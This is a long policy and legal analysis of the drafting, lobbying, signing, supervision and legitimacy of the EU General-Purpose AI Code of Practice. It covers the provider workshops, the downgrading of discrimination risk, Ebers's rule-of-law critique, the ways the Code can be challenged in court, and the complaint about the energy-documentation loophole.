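The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders withdrew on 2 April 2025. It cited the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the Code did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the dangers of AI to reliable information. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) also reports him saying that the organisation would not play the "useful idiots".

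The organisation left three days after written comments had closed, so it gave up very little formal influence and mainly withdrew its name. The Commission regularly cited the number of participants in the Code's favour, and in its letter to the French Senate it described the text as a compromise shaped by more than a thousand stakeholders. An organisation that stayed until the end counted towards that total whether or not the chairs had adopted any of its proposals.

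One civil society representative who stayed told Corporate Europe Observatory that organisations that kept taking part let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that minimum protections might drop further if nobody was there to defend them. Both fears were reasonable, and it is hard to say whether staying or leaving was better. In its *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the French Senate expressed concern about participants leaving and called on the Commission to bring everyone back together.

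Providers could also threaten to walk away, and their threat was much stronger than a press freedom organisation's, because the Code would cover few of the models it was meant for if several large providers refused to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist had said in early 2025 that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. The Commission therefore had a reason to keep providers happy regardless of how good their arguments were.

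### The case for extra access

Jimmy Farrell sees the arrangement as a compromise, because the AI Act didn't require the AI Office to admit civil society at all. This is probably the fairest account of how the arrangement came about. But it only compares the procedure with a worse one that would also have been legal, and it doesn't explain why civil society had to wait until the third draft for a workshop.

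Google's complaint that developers were "heavily outweighed" has more merit than the investigators allowed when they called it a superficial reading. Providers would have to carry out every measure in the Code, but they were a small minority in the Working Groups, and their microphones were muted like everyone else's. A separate meeting was a sensible way to make up for that. The same reasoning supports separate meetings for civil society, which was also a small minority.

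The best argument for the workshops is that providers knew things the drafters needed to know. The third draft, for example, would have required providers of the most advanced models to send the AI Office an "adequacy assessment" of each one, with forecasts of its abilities and plans for reducing its risks. This assessment, which is separate from the assessment of the Code itself under Article 56, would have been due four weeks after the provider first notified the AI Office of the model. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, from April 2025, Microsoft objected that most providers would have to write it before they had finished training the model or run the tests that show what it can do. A drafter who had never trained such a model could easily miss this problem, which a provider would notice immediately.

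Microsoft explained this in a few sentences of a written paper, however, so the example doesn't show that the chairs needed a closed meeting to learn it. They might have needed one to ask follow-up questions or to hear about costs that companies would not put in writing. Even then, they could also have met civil society separately at an early stage. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) dates the civil society workshop to 24 March, six days before the last deadline for written comments.

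The other argument is that the chairs had to find out what companies would accept because the Code needed their signatures. Even a critical civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if the big companies didn't sign. The French Senate's committee saw the same situation as "blackmailing" by providers and asked the Commission not to give in. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was in a stronger position than it realized, because a company that refused to sign would still have to comply with the AI Act and prove that its own methods were good enough.

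They were right about the law, but without a widely signed Code the AI Office would have had to examine each company's methods one by one. That gave it good reason to want signatures and to consult the companies closely, but it didn't justify keeping the minutes of those consultations from the other participants.

### Discrimination becomes an optional risk

The investigators' most specific evidence of influence concerns the list of systemic risks, which the chairs had split in two in the second draft. Providers always had to assess and reduce the risks on the main list, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight. Most risks to fundamental rights were on a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration".

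Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the main list until the third draft, when the chairs made it optional, as Google and Microsoft had asked. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the two companies made the request in identical words, in papers they sent to Member States. Four compulsory risks remained: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. (Torchio and Goodger date the change for discrimination to the second draft, but Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors, two of whom took part in the drafting, agree with the investigators that it came in the third.)

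In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society groups warned that the change would mean outside assessors examined only the risks a provider had selected. Providers could also argue that they owed downstream companies no information about the other risks. A firm building a recruitment tool might then learn nothing about how the underlying model treats applications from women.

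The sequence of events does suggest influence, since the companies made a precise request and the chairs granted it within weeks. The identical wording in the two papers is weaker evidence, because it shows only how the companies lobbied. The investigators took it as a sign of close coordination, which is probably correct, but providers did not hide that they coordinated. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google filed in the German register, presented "shared feedback" from several of them. If Google and Microsoft both copied from a common text, their wording would match. Civil society groups also coordinated their lobbying by writing joint letters.

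Discrimination also does not seem to have been among the companies' main concerns. Neither Google's short *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* nor Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* mentions it. Both papers are about the second draft and concentrate on copyright, trade secrets and outside testing.

The chairs may also have had a legal reason for leaving discrimination off the compulsory list. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Much simpler systems also discriminate, so a drafter could conclude that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models and doesn't belong on the list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised the draft for relying on this interpretation, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also thought this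 appeared to be the drafters' argument.

This argument is contestable, because the same definition also refers to a model's reach and to effects on fundamental rights. Critics replied that a risk can become systemic simply because so many people use the model. The politicians who had negotiated the Act agreed with the critics. On 25 March 2025 Brando Benifei, negotiators from the other main parliamentary groups and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the national governments, wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen. According to De La Feld, they said that making such risks voluntary "was never the intention" and called the reinterpretation "dangerous, undemocratic". The negotiators were best placed to know what they had meant, but a misreading by the chairs would not show that Google had influenced them.

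Political pressure is another possible explanation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a month before the third draft, US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation, and Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". At the civil society workshop in March, someone said that requirements on companies had to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors don't name the person because the meeting was held under the Chatham House rule. This explanation overlaps with lobbying, since Meta and Google had publicly criticised the Code a week before Virkkunen's promise.

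This example also doesn't establish that providers had privileged access. The papers the investigators saw had gone to national governments. If they influenced the chairs, it was most likely because officials passed the request on, and in principle anyone could have used that route. The companies may well have made the same request in the provider workshops or their written comments, but the papers don't show this. Checking would require the minutes, the feedback forms and some record of when the chairs first considered the change. These records might also show whether other participants had asked for it.

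### Requests that the chairs granted and refused

Google's longest paper ran to 102 pages. Anyone who asks for that many changes will get some, if only because others want the same changes or the chairs already planned to make them. The discrimination example is therefore more informative when compared with other requests, including unsuccessful ones.

| Request | Company | Draft it concerned | What happened |
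|---|---|---|---|
| Make large-scale illegal discrimination optional | Google and Microsoft | Second | Optional in the third draft |
| Limit copyright checks to "reasonable efforts" | Google | Second | The third draft used these words for checks on datasets from others |
| Drop adequacy assessments for individual models | Microsoft | Third | Gone from the final Code |
| Make outside assessment of models voluntary | Microsoft | Third | Still required in the final Code, with an exception |
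| Make harmful manipulation optional | Microsoft | Third | Still compulsory in the final Code |

The copyright request looks like a closer match than the one on discrimination, because the chairs used Google's own phrase, "reasonable and proportionate efforts". But they had already used it in another copyright measure in the second draft, so they could have taken it from there. Lawyers also use the phrase often. On adequacy assessments, Microsoft made a good point about timing, and the chairs might have accepted it from anybody.

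The clearest case of the chairs refusing providers is the dispute over outside assessment. Google objected in February to compulsory assessment by third parties. Microsoft argued in April that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, and that there were still too few qualified assessors. The chairs kept the requirement despite these objections from two of the largest providers, though Torchio and Goodger note an exception for models that are "similarly safe" to ones that already comply.

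The final Code also moved partway back towards the critics' position on systemic risk. It still names the four compulsory risks, but signatories must now look systematically for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide whether any are systemic. Torchio and Goodger welcomed this, although they wanted a later version to mention discrimination explicitly. On the day of publication, the German digital industry association Bitkom criticised the same duty as a tightening of the rules. The chairs made this change during the months when, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, a few companies had the best access. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that those companies dictated the text, though Torchio and Goodger also thought that many of the significant concessions dated from the same period.

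The companies were only partly satisfied. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Google signed but still objected to departures from EU copyright law and to steps that might slow approvals. These objections are weak evidence that Google lacked influence, because a company loses almost nothing by complaining about a rule. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and requirements stricter than the Act's, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The AI Office had invited Meta to the same workshops as Google.

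## How the finished text was assessed, signed and kept up to date

The AI Office had planned to present the finished Code at a closing Plenary, where providers could say whether they expected to use it. A joint closing event took place on 3 July 2025, a week before publication. It is unclear whether the whole Plenary attended or whether any provider announced its plans there. On 10 July the AI Office thanked participants in a message that linked to the published text. CEPIC told its members that the Working Groups had "officially ended with this message".

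After that, participants had no formal role. The Commission and the AI Board had to assess the Code, and providers had to decide whether to sign it.

### The adequacy assessment

The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, 22 days after the Code came out and one day before the providers' duties began to apply. It mainly assessed whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission found the Code did cover them.

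The Commission assessed the Code by comparing its contents with the Act. For instance, the Code provides for simulations and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model) to address the duty in Article 55 to evaluate models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission counted twelve commitments in the Code, compared with 18 in the third draft. The Commission also concluded that the Code contributes to the proper application of the Act, but Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission left room for later monitoring and changes.

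The AI Board assessed the Code separately, though the exact date is less clear. The Commission's opinion referred to that assessment as still to come, while Partnership on AI wrote in the same week that both bodies had approved the Code.

A negative assessment was never very likely, because it would have left providers without a recognised way to show compliance just before their new duties began, and the Commission would have needed time to write common rules instead. The AI Office also seems to have expected approval. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, although the main benefit of signing depended on an assessment that the Commission published only on that day.

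The legal test concerns what the Code covers, so complaints about missing minutes or unequal access gave the Commission no obvious ground for rejecting it. Complaints about gaps in the text were more relevant. For example, the later complaint to the Ombudsman about energy data was in effect a claim that the Code did not cover everything it should.

### Who signed

The AI Office invited signatures on 17 July 2025 and set no deadline. In September 2026, the European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and European developers such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs.

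Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which carries the heaviest duties. Article 56 provides for the reverse, a partial signature covering only transparency and copyright. Because xAI did not sign the chapters on those two subjects, it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on them.

Meta, which had publicly refused to sign in July 2025, was still missing from the list of signatories, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

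Eleven of the companies invited to the provider workshops are known by name, and six of them signed in full. The other five are Meta, Apple, Hugging Face, SoftBank and Silo AI. Meta refused to sign, but it is less clear why the other four are not listed as signatories. Some may not have a model that needs the Code, and the Commission lists only signatories that agree to be listed. The workshops did not guarantee a signature, but the AI Office got signatures from most of the large American developers it had worried about losing.

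### The Commission never seems to have used an implementing act

Until July 2026, the Commission had the power to give the Code general validity through a binding implementing act. It does not appear to have used that power.

The European Union removed the Commission's power to give codes of practice general validity in the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, known as the "digital omnibus". In recital 41, the legislators justified the removal by citing the limited legal effect of codes. This would have been an odd argument if the Commission had already given the Code general validity, which suggests that it had not.

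The Code therefore remains voluntary and rests only on the adequacy assessment. The omnibus also limits the AI Board to advising the Commission on the next version. This gives national governments less formal influence over future versions, though the Commission would probably hesitate to approve a text that most of them opposed.

### What signing changes in supervision

| | Provider that signed | Provider that did not sign |
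|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By other adequate means, which it must report and explain to the AI Office |
| What the AI Office concentrates on | Whether the provider follows the Code | Whether the provider's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and access to models | The normal number | Possibly more, throughout the life of a model |
| Incomplete compliance in the first year | The AI Office assumed good faith and offered to help | No such promise |
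| Maximum fine | The same | The same |

A provider can sign only some chapters, but the advantages of signing then apply only to those chapters. It can also withdraw at any time.

The European Commission promised not to "reproach" signatories for violating the Act if they hadn't fully implemented the Code immediately after signing. This helped with measures that take time, such as better protection against intruders. The promise protected signatories less than it might seem, because the Commission couldn't fine any provider during the first year after signing anyway.

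Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so providers can't yet be fined for missing paperwork on those models.

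The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. By August, he writes, the AI Office expected providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

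The phrase "its three chapters" is telling if it reflects the AI Office's own view. The law requires a company that didn't sign the Code to comply with the Act, not with the Code. But the FAQ suggests that such a company explain how it complies through a "gap analysis", which compares its own measures with those in the Code. Meta, which refused to sign, could argue that the Act doesn't require a particular measure, but it may well have to make that argument with reference to the Code.

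Signatories also face questions from the Commission. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Future of Life Institute). It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

In an open letter described in the same newsletter, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety organisation CeSIA asked EU leaders to enforce the Code fully, with fines and removal from the market as last resorts. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission formally enforces the Act, not the Code, but for a signatory the difference is fairly small in practice.

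The AI Office opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. A firm that never got the information it needed about a model can now report this, whether or not the drafters adopted its comments.

### Who takes part in revising and interpreting the Code

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than the summer of 2027. It may also propose a faster procedure for updates. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came with the chairs' recommendations on reviewing the Code, but the Commission's FAQ gives the chairs no role in later versions.

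Under the FAQ, signatories have the clearest role in updates. The AI Office will send them any updated text "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. There is no similar promise to the thousand or so participants who commented on the original. The AI Office could call a new Plenary, but the Act doesn't oblige it to. It is unclear how the AI Office would treat a company that signed the first version but not the second.

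The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a body of signatories meant to help them apply the Code consistently. As the Commission describes it, civil society and rightsholders have no seat on the taskforce.

The Taskforce's discussions can affect what the Code means in practice, although the Taskforce doesn't rewrite it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered "marginal-risk" clauses, among other topics. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that could help attackers break into hospitals, but a competitor releases one first. Under such a clause, the company could consider releasing its own model because the danger already exists. The AI Office told signatories that they could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and safeguards.

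This was a cautious answer, but independent safety researchers would have had a lot to say on the subject. The same meeting covered the information that signatories must publish about their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. This information is meant for rightsholders, who are the best judges of whether they can use it. The AI Office does publish reports of the meetings, so outsiders can learn what the participants discussed. Most outsiders learned less than that about the provider workshops during the drafting.

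Formal studies can also settle the Code's meaning without changing its text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It considers the commitment's wording, context and purpose, as lawyers do with statutes, and turns the result into a checklist for providers. The need for such a study supports the earlier concern about the drafters' limited experience of legal writing.

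Civil society is represented on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act as a whole. On 16 November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, who had co-written one of the sharper criticisms of the third draft. The AI Office briefed the Forum on enforcement, and members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for future advice. The Forum gives critics of the Code regular contact with the AI Office, but it does not give them a place in the Taskforce, where signatories discuss what particular measures require.

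### The later code on AI-generated content

The AI Office soon had a chance to repeat or change its procedure with a second code. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to mark and label certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, and provides for a code to help them. This code covers the content rather than the models that generate it, which are the subject of the General-Purpose AI Code.

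The AI Office kept the basic arrangement of an open call alongside a public consultation, a Plenary, thematic Working Groups, and independent chairs and vice-chairs. The early pace was also almost the same. The call opened on 4 September 2025 and the first Plenary met 62 days later, on 5 November, the same interval as in 2024. The first draft followed on 17 December, after 42 days, compared with 45 in 2024.

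There were only two Working Groups this time, one on how providers of AI systems should mark their output and one on how the organisations using those systems should label it. The division was simpler than in 2024, when Group 1 had to handle both transparency and copyright. Participants had 37 days to comment on the first draft, until 23 January 2026, instead of 14, although the period again included Christmas. The AI Office also planned two drafts before the final text instead of three. Participants therefore had fewer chances to comment but more time to prepare their first response, which probably helped small organisations overall.

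The incentives for companies to cooperate were similar. Under the amended Article 50, the Commission assesses this code in the same way as the General-Purpose AI Code and may write common rules if it finds the code inadequate. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve either code by implementing act.

More than 180 organisations had signed the second code by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That is more than eight times the number of full signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code. The ratio doesn't measure how persuasive the second procedure was, because the second code had many more potential signatories. Far more organisations make or use systems that generate text and images than develop general-purpose models.

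## Whether the process was a legitimate way to make rules

A company doesn't break the law just by ignoring the Code. But the more the Code works like a rule rather than advice, the more it matters who wrote it, and the more reasonably the people it affects can ask why they should accept it. A procedure is legitimate, roughly, if it gives them a good reason to accept the result even when they would have preferred something else.

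### How a voluntary code can work like a rule

The Commission approved the Code and also enforces the AI Act, so when it found the Code adequate, it showed every provider what it would normally accept as enough. For instance, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their most advanced models but doesn't specify how thoroughly, while the Code does. An official who later examines the tests of a company that hasn't signed the Code will probably compare them with what the Code specifies, even if no one intended this.

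A provider that stays outside the Code also has more work to do, because it must justify its own methods. Even if it sincerely thinks they are as good as the Code's, it can't know whether the AI Office will agree, and a wrong guess could now lead to penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model as well as fine its provider. A cautious lawyer would advise signing unless the Code contains something the company can't accept. Meta refused and xAI signed only one chapter, so the choice is real, at least for companies with the resources to stay outside the Code.

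The study of Commitment 8 that the European Commission published treats the Code as more than advice. It applies general principles of EU law to the Code, including *effet utile*, which means reading a provision so that it achieves its purpose.

### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in a decision, usually through elections. Output legitimacy comes from solving the problem well. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the EU, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure for reaching the decision is open, efficient and accountable, and whether it includes the people with a stake in the matter. Schmidt thought that good results can partly make up for a lack of say. She thought a good procedure can't make up for bad results, although a bad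 procedure can discredit good ones.

Most of the Code's input legitimacy comes from the AI Act. Torchio and Goodger call the Act "democratically legitimised", and the politicians who adopted it decided that codes would supply the detail. The Plenary gave some people a more direct say, but its thousand members had applied for their places and nobody had elected them, so they did not represent the European public. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) mentions observers who liked the open process but thought its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out.

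Most complaints about the drafting concern throughput. They include unequal access, minutes that didn't arrive, the rushed schedule, and the contractors' commercial ties, which were the subject of the complaint Kroet reported.

It is too early to say much about output. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, and it is hard to know whether signatories' models are safer than they would have been without the Code. Companies may sign a rule they think is bad, so the number of signatures doesn't settle the question. Chatham House thought that many had signed to avoid the risk of non-compliance or damage to their reputation, and in July 2025 the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying both the Act and the Code.

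### Ebers's argument that the Code needed a proper legal procedure

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, attacked the procedure in April 2025, when the third draft was out and the final text was still three months away. His argument in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) goes roughly like this:

1. Harmonised standards turn broad legal duties into technical detail. Companies may ignore them in theory, but the cost and trouble of doing so usually lead them to comply.
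2. The EU's Court of Justice therefore treats these standards as "part of EU law", which means that the bodies that write them must respect the rule of law.
3. The Code does the same job until standards exist. Once the Commission approves it, compliance will bring a presumption of conformity, and the Court will regard it as part of EU law too.
4. The drafting must therefore follow a procedure that respects the rule of law. Standards have one, in Regulation 1025/2012. The Code has only Article 56, which "vaguely authorizes" the AI Office to invite people.

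Ebers concluded that the process had "no structured rules, no transparency, and no democratic safeguards". He objected that the law set no procedure for the chairs to follow, and that they were writing rules from the top down in a great hurry. He did not doubt their technical expertise or their willingness to listen.

He also warned that the Commission could exceed its powers by approving the Code. He expected it to use an implementing act, which is not allowed to add anything to the law it implements, and he and much of the industry believed that the Code contained duties that the Act doesn't.

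### What the Court has held about standards

Ebers is right about the Court's view of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued its supplier over crushed rock that damaged a building in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such material, and the Court agreed, although a private body had written the standard. It pointed out that the Commission had requested the standard and supervised the work, that the standard implemented an EU directive, and that it had legal effects, mainly a presumption of conformity, once the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

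The Court built on this in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that the public interest in reading texts that form part of EU law was more important.

The Code resembles these standards quite closely. The Commission started the work and stayed involved throughout, and the Code helps carry out an EU law. But the Code gives no presumption of conformity. Since that presumption was one of the Court's main reasons in both cases, it is quite uncertain how the Court would classify the Code. Ebers wrote that there was "little doubt" about the classification, but he expected the Code to give the presumption. The Court might still decide that the practical pressure to follow the Code is enough to treat it like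 the standards.

Even if it did, the conclusion about procedure would need a further argument. The Court drew fairly limited consequences from the status of standards. It held that it could interpret them and that people had to be able to read them. It did not say who must write a standard or whose comments the writers must answer. The Code does better than most standards by the test of the 2024 judgment, because anyone can download it for free. Ebers could reply that the rule of law requires more than access to the finished text, and many lawyers would agree, but these two judgments don't establish that.

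### The implementing act that never came

Ebers wrote that the Code would "only take effect if approved" by an implementing act. But the original Article 56, reproduced on the legal website SpringLex (2024), says only that the Commission "may" approve a code this way, and the Commission never seems to have done so. Ebers's reading was more reasonable in April 2025 than it looks now, because the legislators did not settle what counts as approval until the following year.

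The warning about overreach is much weaker because the Commission didn't use its power to adopt an implementing act. A provider that thinks a measure goes beyond the Act can therefore decline to sign.

However, the checks that come with an implementing act disappeared too. National representatives would have had to vote on the draft, the Commission would have had to publish the act in the Official Journal, and courts could clearly have reviewed it. Without these steps, the Commission still got a text that companies treat much like a rule. This seems a better objection than Ebers's, though the two are similar.

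### Whether Parliament and the Member States were absent

The European Parliament and the Member States each had their own meetings with the chairs, and the AI Board had a formal role in assessing the code. Ebers therefore goes too far in saying that the drafting went ahead "without input from the European Parliament" and without oversight from Member States.

Ebers is right if he means that the Parliament had no control over the Code, since it could not amend, delay or reject it. When the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act thought that the third draft misread it, they could only write to the Commission to say so. But an implementing act would hardly have helped them. The Parliament can warn that a draft implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers, and the Commission must then reconsider the draft, but the Parliament can't block it. It can veto a delegated act, which the Commission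 uses to supplement or amend the less essential parts of a law. Opponents who want elected politicians to decide should therefore ask for a delegated act or for more detail in the AI Act itself.

His point about the lack of standards experts holds up better, at least for the thirteen drafters.

### The Code compared with standards and implementing acts

The table shows what the law required in each case when the AI Office organised the drafting.

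| | Harmonised standard | Implementing act | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Technical committees of the European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Commission officials | Open in law; in practice thirteen outside experts |
| Who must get a hearing | Standards bodies must encourage small firms and consumer, environmental and social groups to take part | A committee of national representatives | Nobody in particular |
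| What must be public | Work programmes, and a reference to the standard in the Official Journal | Committee agendas, drafts, voting results and the final act | The adequacy assessment |
| Who votes | National standards bodies | The national representatives | Nobody |
| What the Parliament can do | Object to a standard | Warn that the Commission is exceeding its powers | Nothing formal |
| Review by courts | They can interpret the standard and review the Commission's decision to recognise it | They can review and annul the act | Uncertain |

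The AI Office did far more than the law required, so when it failed to do something it had promised, it hadn't necessarily broken the law. For example, participants who never received the workshop minutes could complain that the AI Office had broken a promise, but they couldn't point to an article of the Act that it had breached.

Regulation 1025/2012 also gives the Commission a useful power that Article 56 does not. If a Member State or the Parliament objects to part of a harmonised standard, the Commission can recognise the standard "with restriction", withholding the presumption of conformity from the faulty part and accepting the rest.

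The procedure looks more independent than those used for the EU's earlier codes. The organisations that were going to sign the 2022 disinformation code wrote it themselves, following guidance from the Commission. They included fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as platforms, but the companies were still negotiating their own commitments. Providers of AI models had extra meetings with the drafters of the General-Purpose AI Code, but did not write it themselves.

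### An older EU test for co-regulation

Co-regulation means that legislators set the aims and leave others to work out how to achieve them. Ebers describes it as the core strategy of the AI Act. In a 2003 agreement on better law-making, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission ruled out co-regulation where "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake" or where rules had to apply uniformly in all Member States. They also wanted the parties involved to be representative. A new agreement replaced this one in 2016 and dropped these limits, so they did not bind the AI Office.

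They are still a sensible test, and the Code would have had trouble passing it. Thirteen unelected people decided whether the most advanced providers must always check their models for large-scale discrimination, which is a question of fundamental rights. A defender could say that the legislators had already made the important political choices in the Act and left the drafters only to apply them. That argument is strong for much of the Code, such as the form for documenting a model, but weak for the list of systemic risks, because the drafters and the Act's own negotiators disagreed about what the legislators had chosen.

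### The case for the procedure

Ebers compares the Code with harmonised standards, which do not set a very high bar for participation because industry experts mostly write them. A digital rights group that wants to influence a standard has to join a technical committee, usually through a national body, and then keep up with the work for years. To influence the Code, it had to fill in a form and could then comment on three complete drafts, which were also public.

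Standard-setting has its own problem with openness, which a regulation on standards evidently didn't solve. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more transparency in how standards bodies develop the harmonised standards for AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Time is another argument for the procedure. Ebers himself noted that work on standards for general-purpose models was at an early and mostly informal stage. Waiting for those standards would have left providers with legal duties and no recognised way to show that they met them. The realistic alternative was for the Commission to write common rules itself under Article 56. National governments would have voted on those rules, and there would have been a clear route to challenge them in court, but the public would probably have seen only one draft, late in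 the process. The Code is therefore the better option for someone who cares more about who gets to comment than about formal accountability.

Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, praised the process most enthusiastically. It argued in August 2025 that the Code's creators had given future decision-makers "a playbook for democratically making decisions about AI", and that the world could learn from their "transparent, inclusive process".

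"Inclusive" is fair by the usual standards of technical rule-making. "Transparent" fits the drafts but not the provider workshops. "Democratically" is a stretch if it implies that participants or their representatives made the decisions, since they gave advice and the chairs decided. Chatham House was also less certain than these words suggest. It expected the process to provide "cautionary tales" as well as good practice, and it listed problems the drafting had not solved, such as how to keep an open consultation from becoming overcrowded and which meetings to close.

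It therefore proposed that the AI Office and the drafters publish a report on what had worked and what hadn't. This was a good idea and would have taken fairly little work. The AI Office does not appear to have published one. A playbook for other governments would have to explain, for example, how the chairs chose between conflicting comments.

### Who can challenge the result

The most direct way to challenge an EU measure is to ask the EU courts to annul it. They can annul only acts of EU bodies that are meant to have legal effects, and the treaty excludes recommendations and opinions. The Code itself is a poor target because outside experts wrote it and nobody has to follow it. The Commission's adequacy assessment is a better target. Its official title is an "opinion", but the courts look at what an act does, not what it is called. A challenger could argue that a positive assessment turns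 a text into an approved code, and that only companies that do not adhere to such a code have to prove "alternative adequate means of compliance".

This argument became stronger in July 2026, when the legislators made clear that the assessment alone is enough for approval. By then, the time limit of about two months for challenging the 2025 assessment had passed. An assessment of a revised Code would start a new period.

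The challenger would also need standing. Member States and the Parliament have it automatically, but a company or an association usually has to show that the act affects it directly and, in many cases, individually, meaning in a way that sets it apart from everyone else. A writers' federation would find it very hard to show an individual effect, since the Code affects its members in the same way as millions of other authors.

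The Commission's assessment might also be challenged indirectly, through a national court. In a 2021 judgment on guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the Court of Justice held that the French banking federation could not have had them annulled directly, because they weren't binding, but that a national court could still ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. The validity of the Commission's assessment could come up in a copyright case in Munich, for example. It would come up less often than in banking, because the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models itself, so national authorities make few decisions that could be challenged in a national court.

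Providers have a much better option, because they can challenge a Commission fine in court, where the judges can cancel, reduce or raise it. A provider could argue that the Commission had treated the Code as binding or had demanded more than the Act does.

Nobody has an equivalent option if the Code demands too little. When a provider follows a lenient measure and the Commission is satisfied, there is no fine to challenge in court. Those who want stricter rules can lobby for a revision or complain to the Ombudsman, who can't issue binding orders. This imbalance is probably the most serious weakness in the Code's accountability, and it would exist even if the drafting had been perfectly fair.

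### The energy complaint, case 3162/2025/MIK

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the AI Act through the legislative process, encountered this problem with energy documentation. Article 53 requires providers to document how much energy a model consumes. Providers that don't know can base the figure on the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide by the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The Code includes a form for this documentation. But according to the Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes lower-emission software, providers can claim an exemption if they lack "critical information from compute or hardware provider".

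Suppose a start-up trains a model on 2,000 rented chips for 60 days and the cloud company won't disclose how much electricity the chips used. The start-up still knows it paid for 2.88 million chip-hours. If each chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, the training took roughly two million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. The Act seems to call for such an estimate, while the Code might let the start-up leave the figure out. The drafters may have meant the exemption only for providers that can't make even a rough estimate, but there are probably few such providers, since a provider nearly always knows how much computing it bought.

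Lagodinsky objected to the Code before the Commission approved it. On 29 July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that he wanted the Commission to use its adequacy assessment to fix the "loophole". Three days later the Commission found the Code adequate, and it told him it could only accept or reject the whole text.

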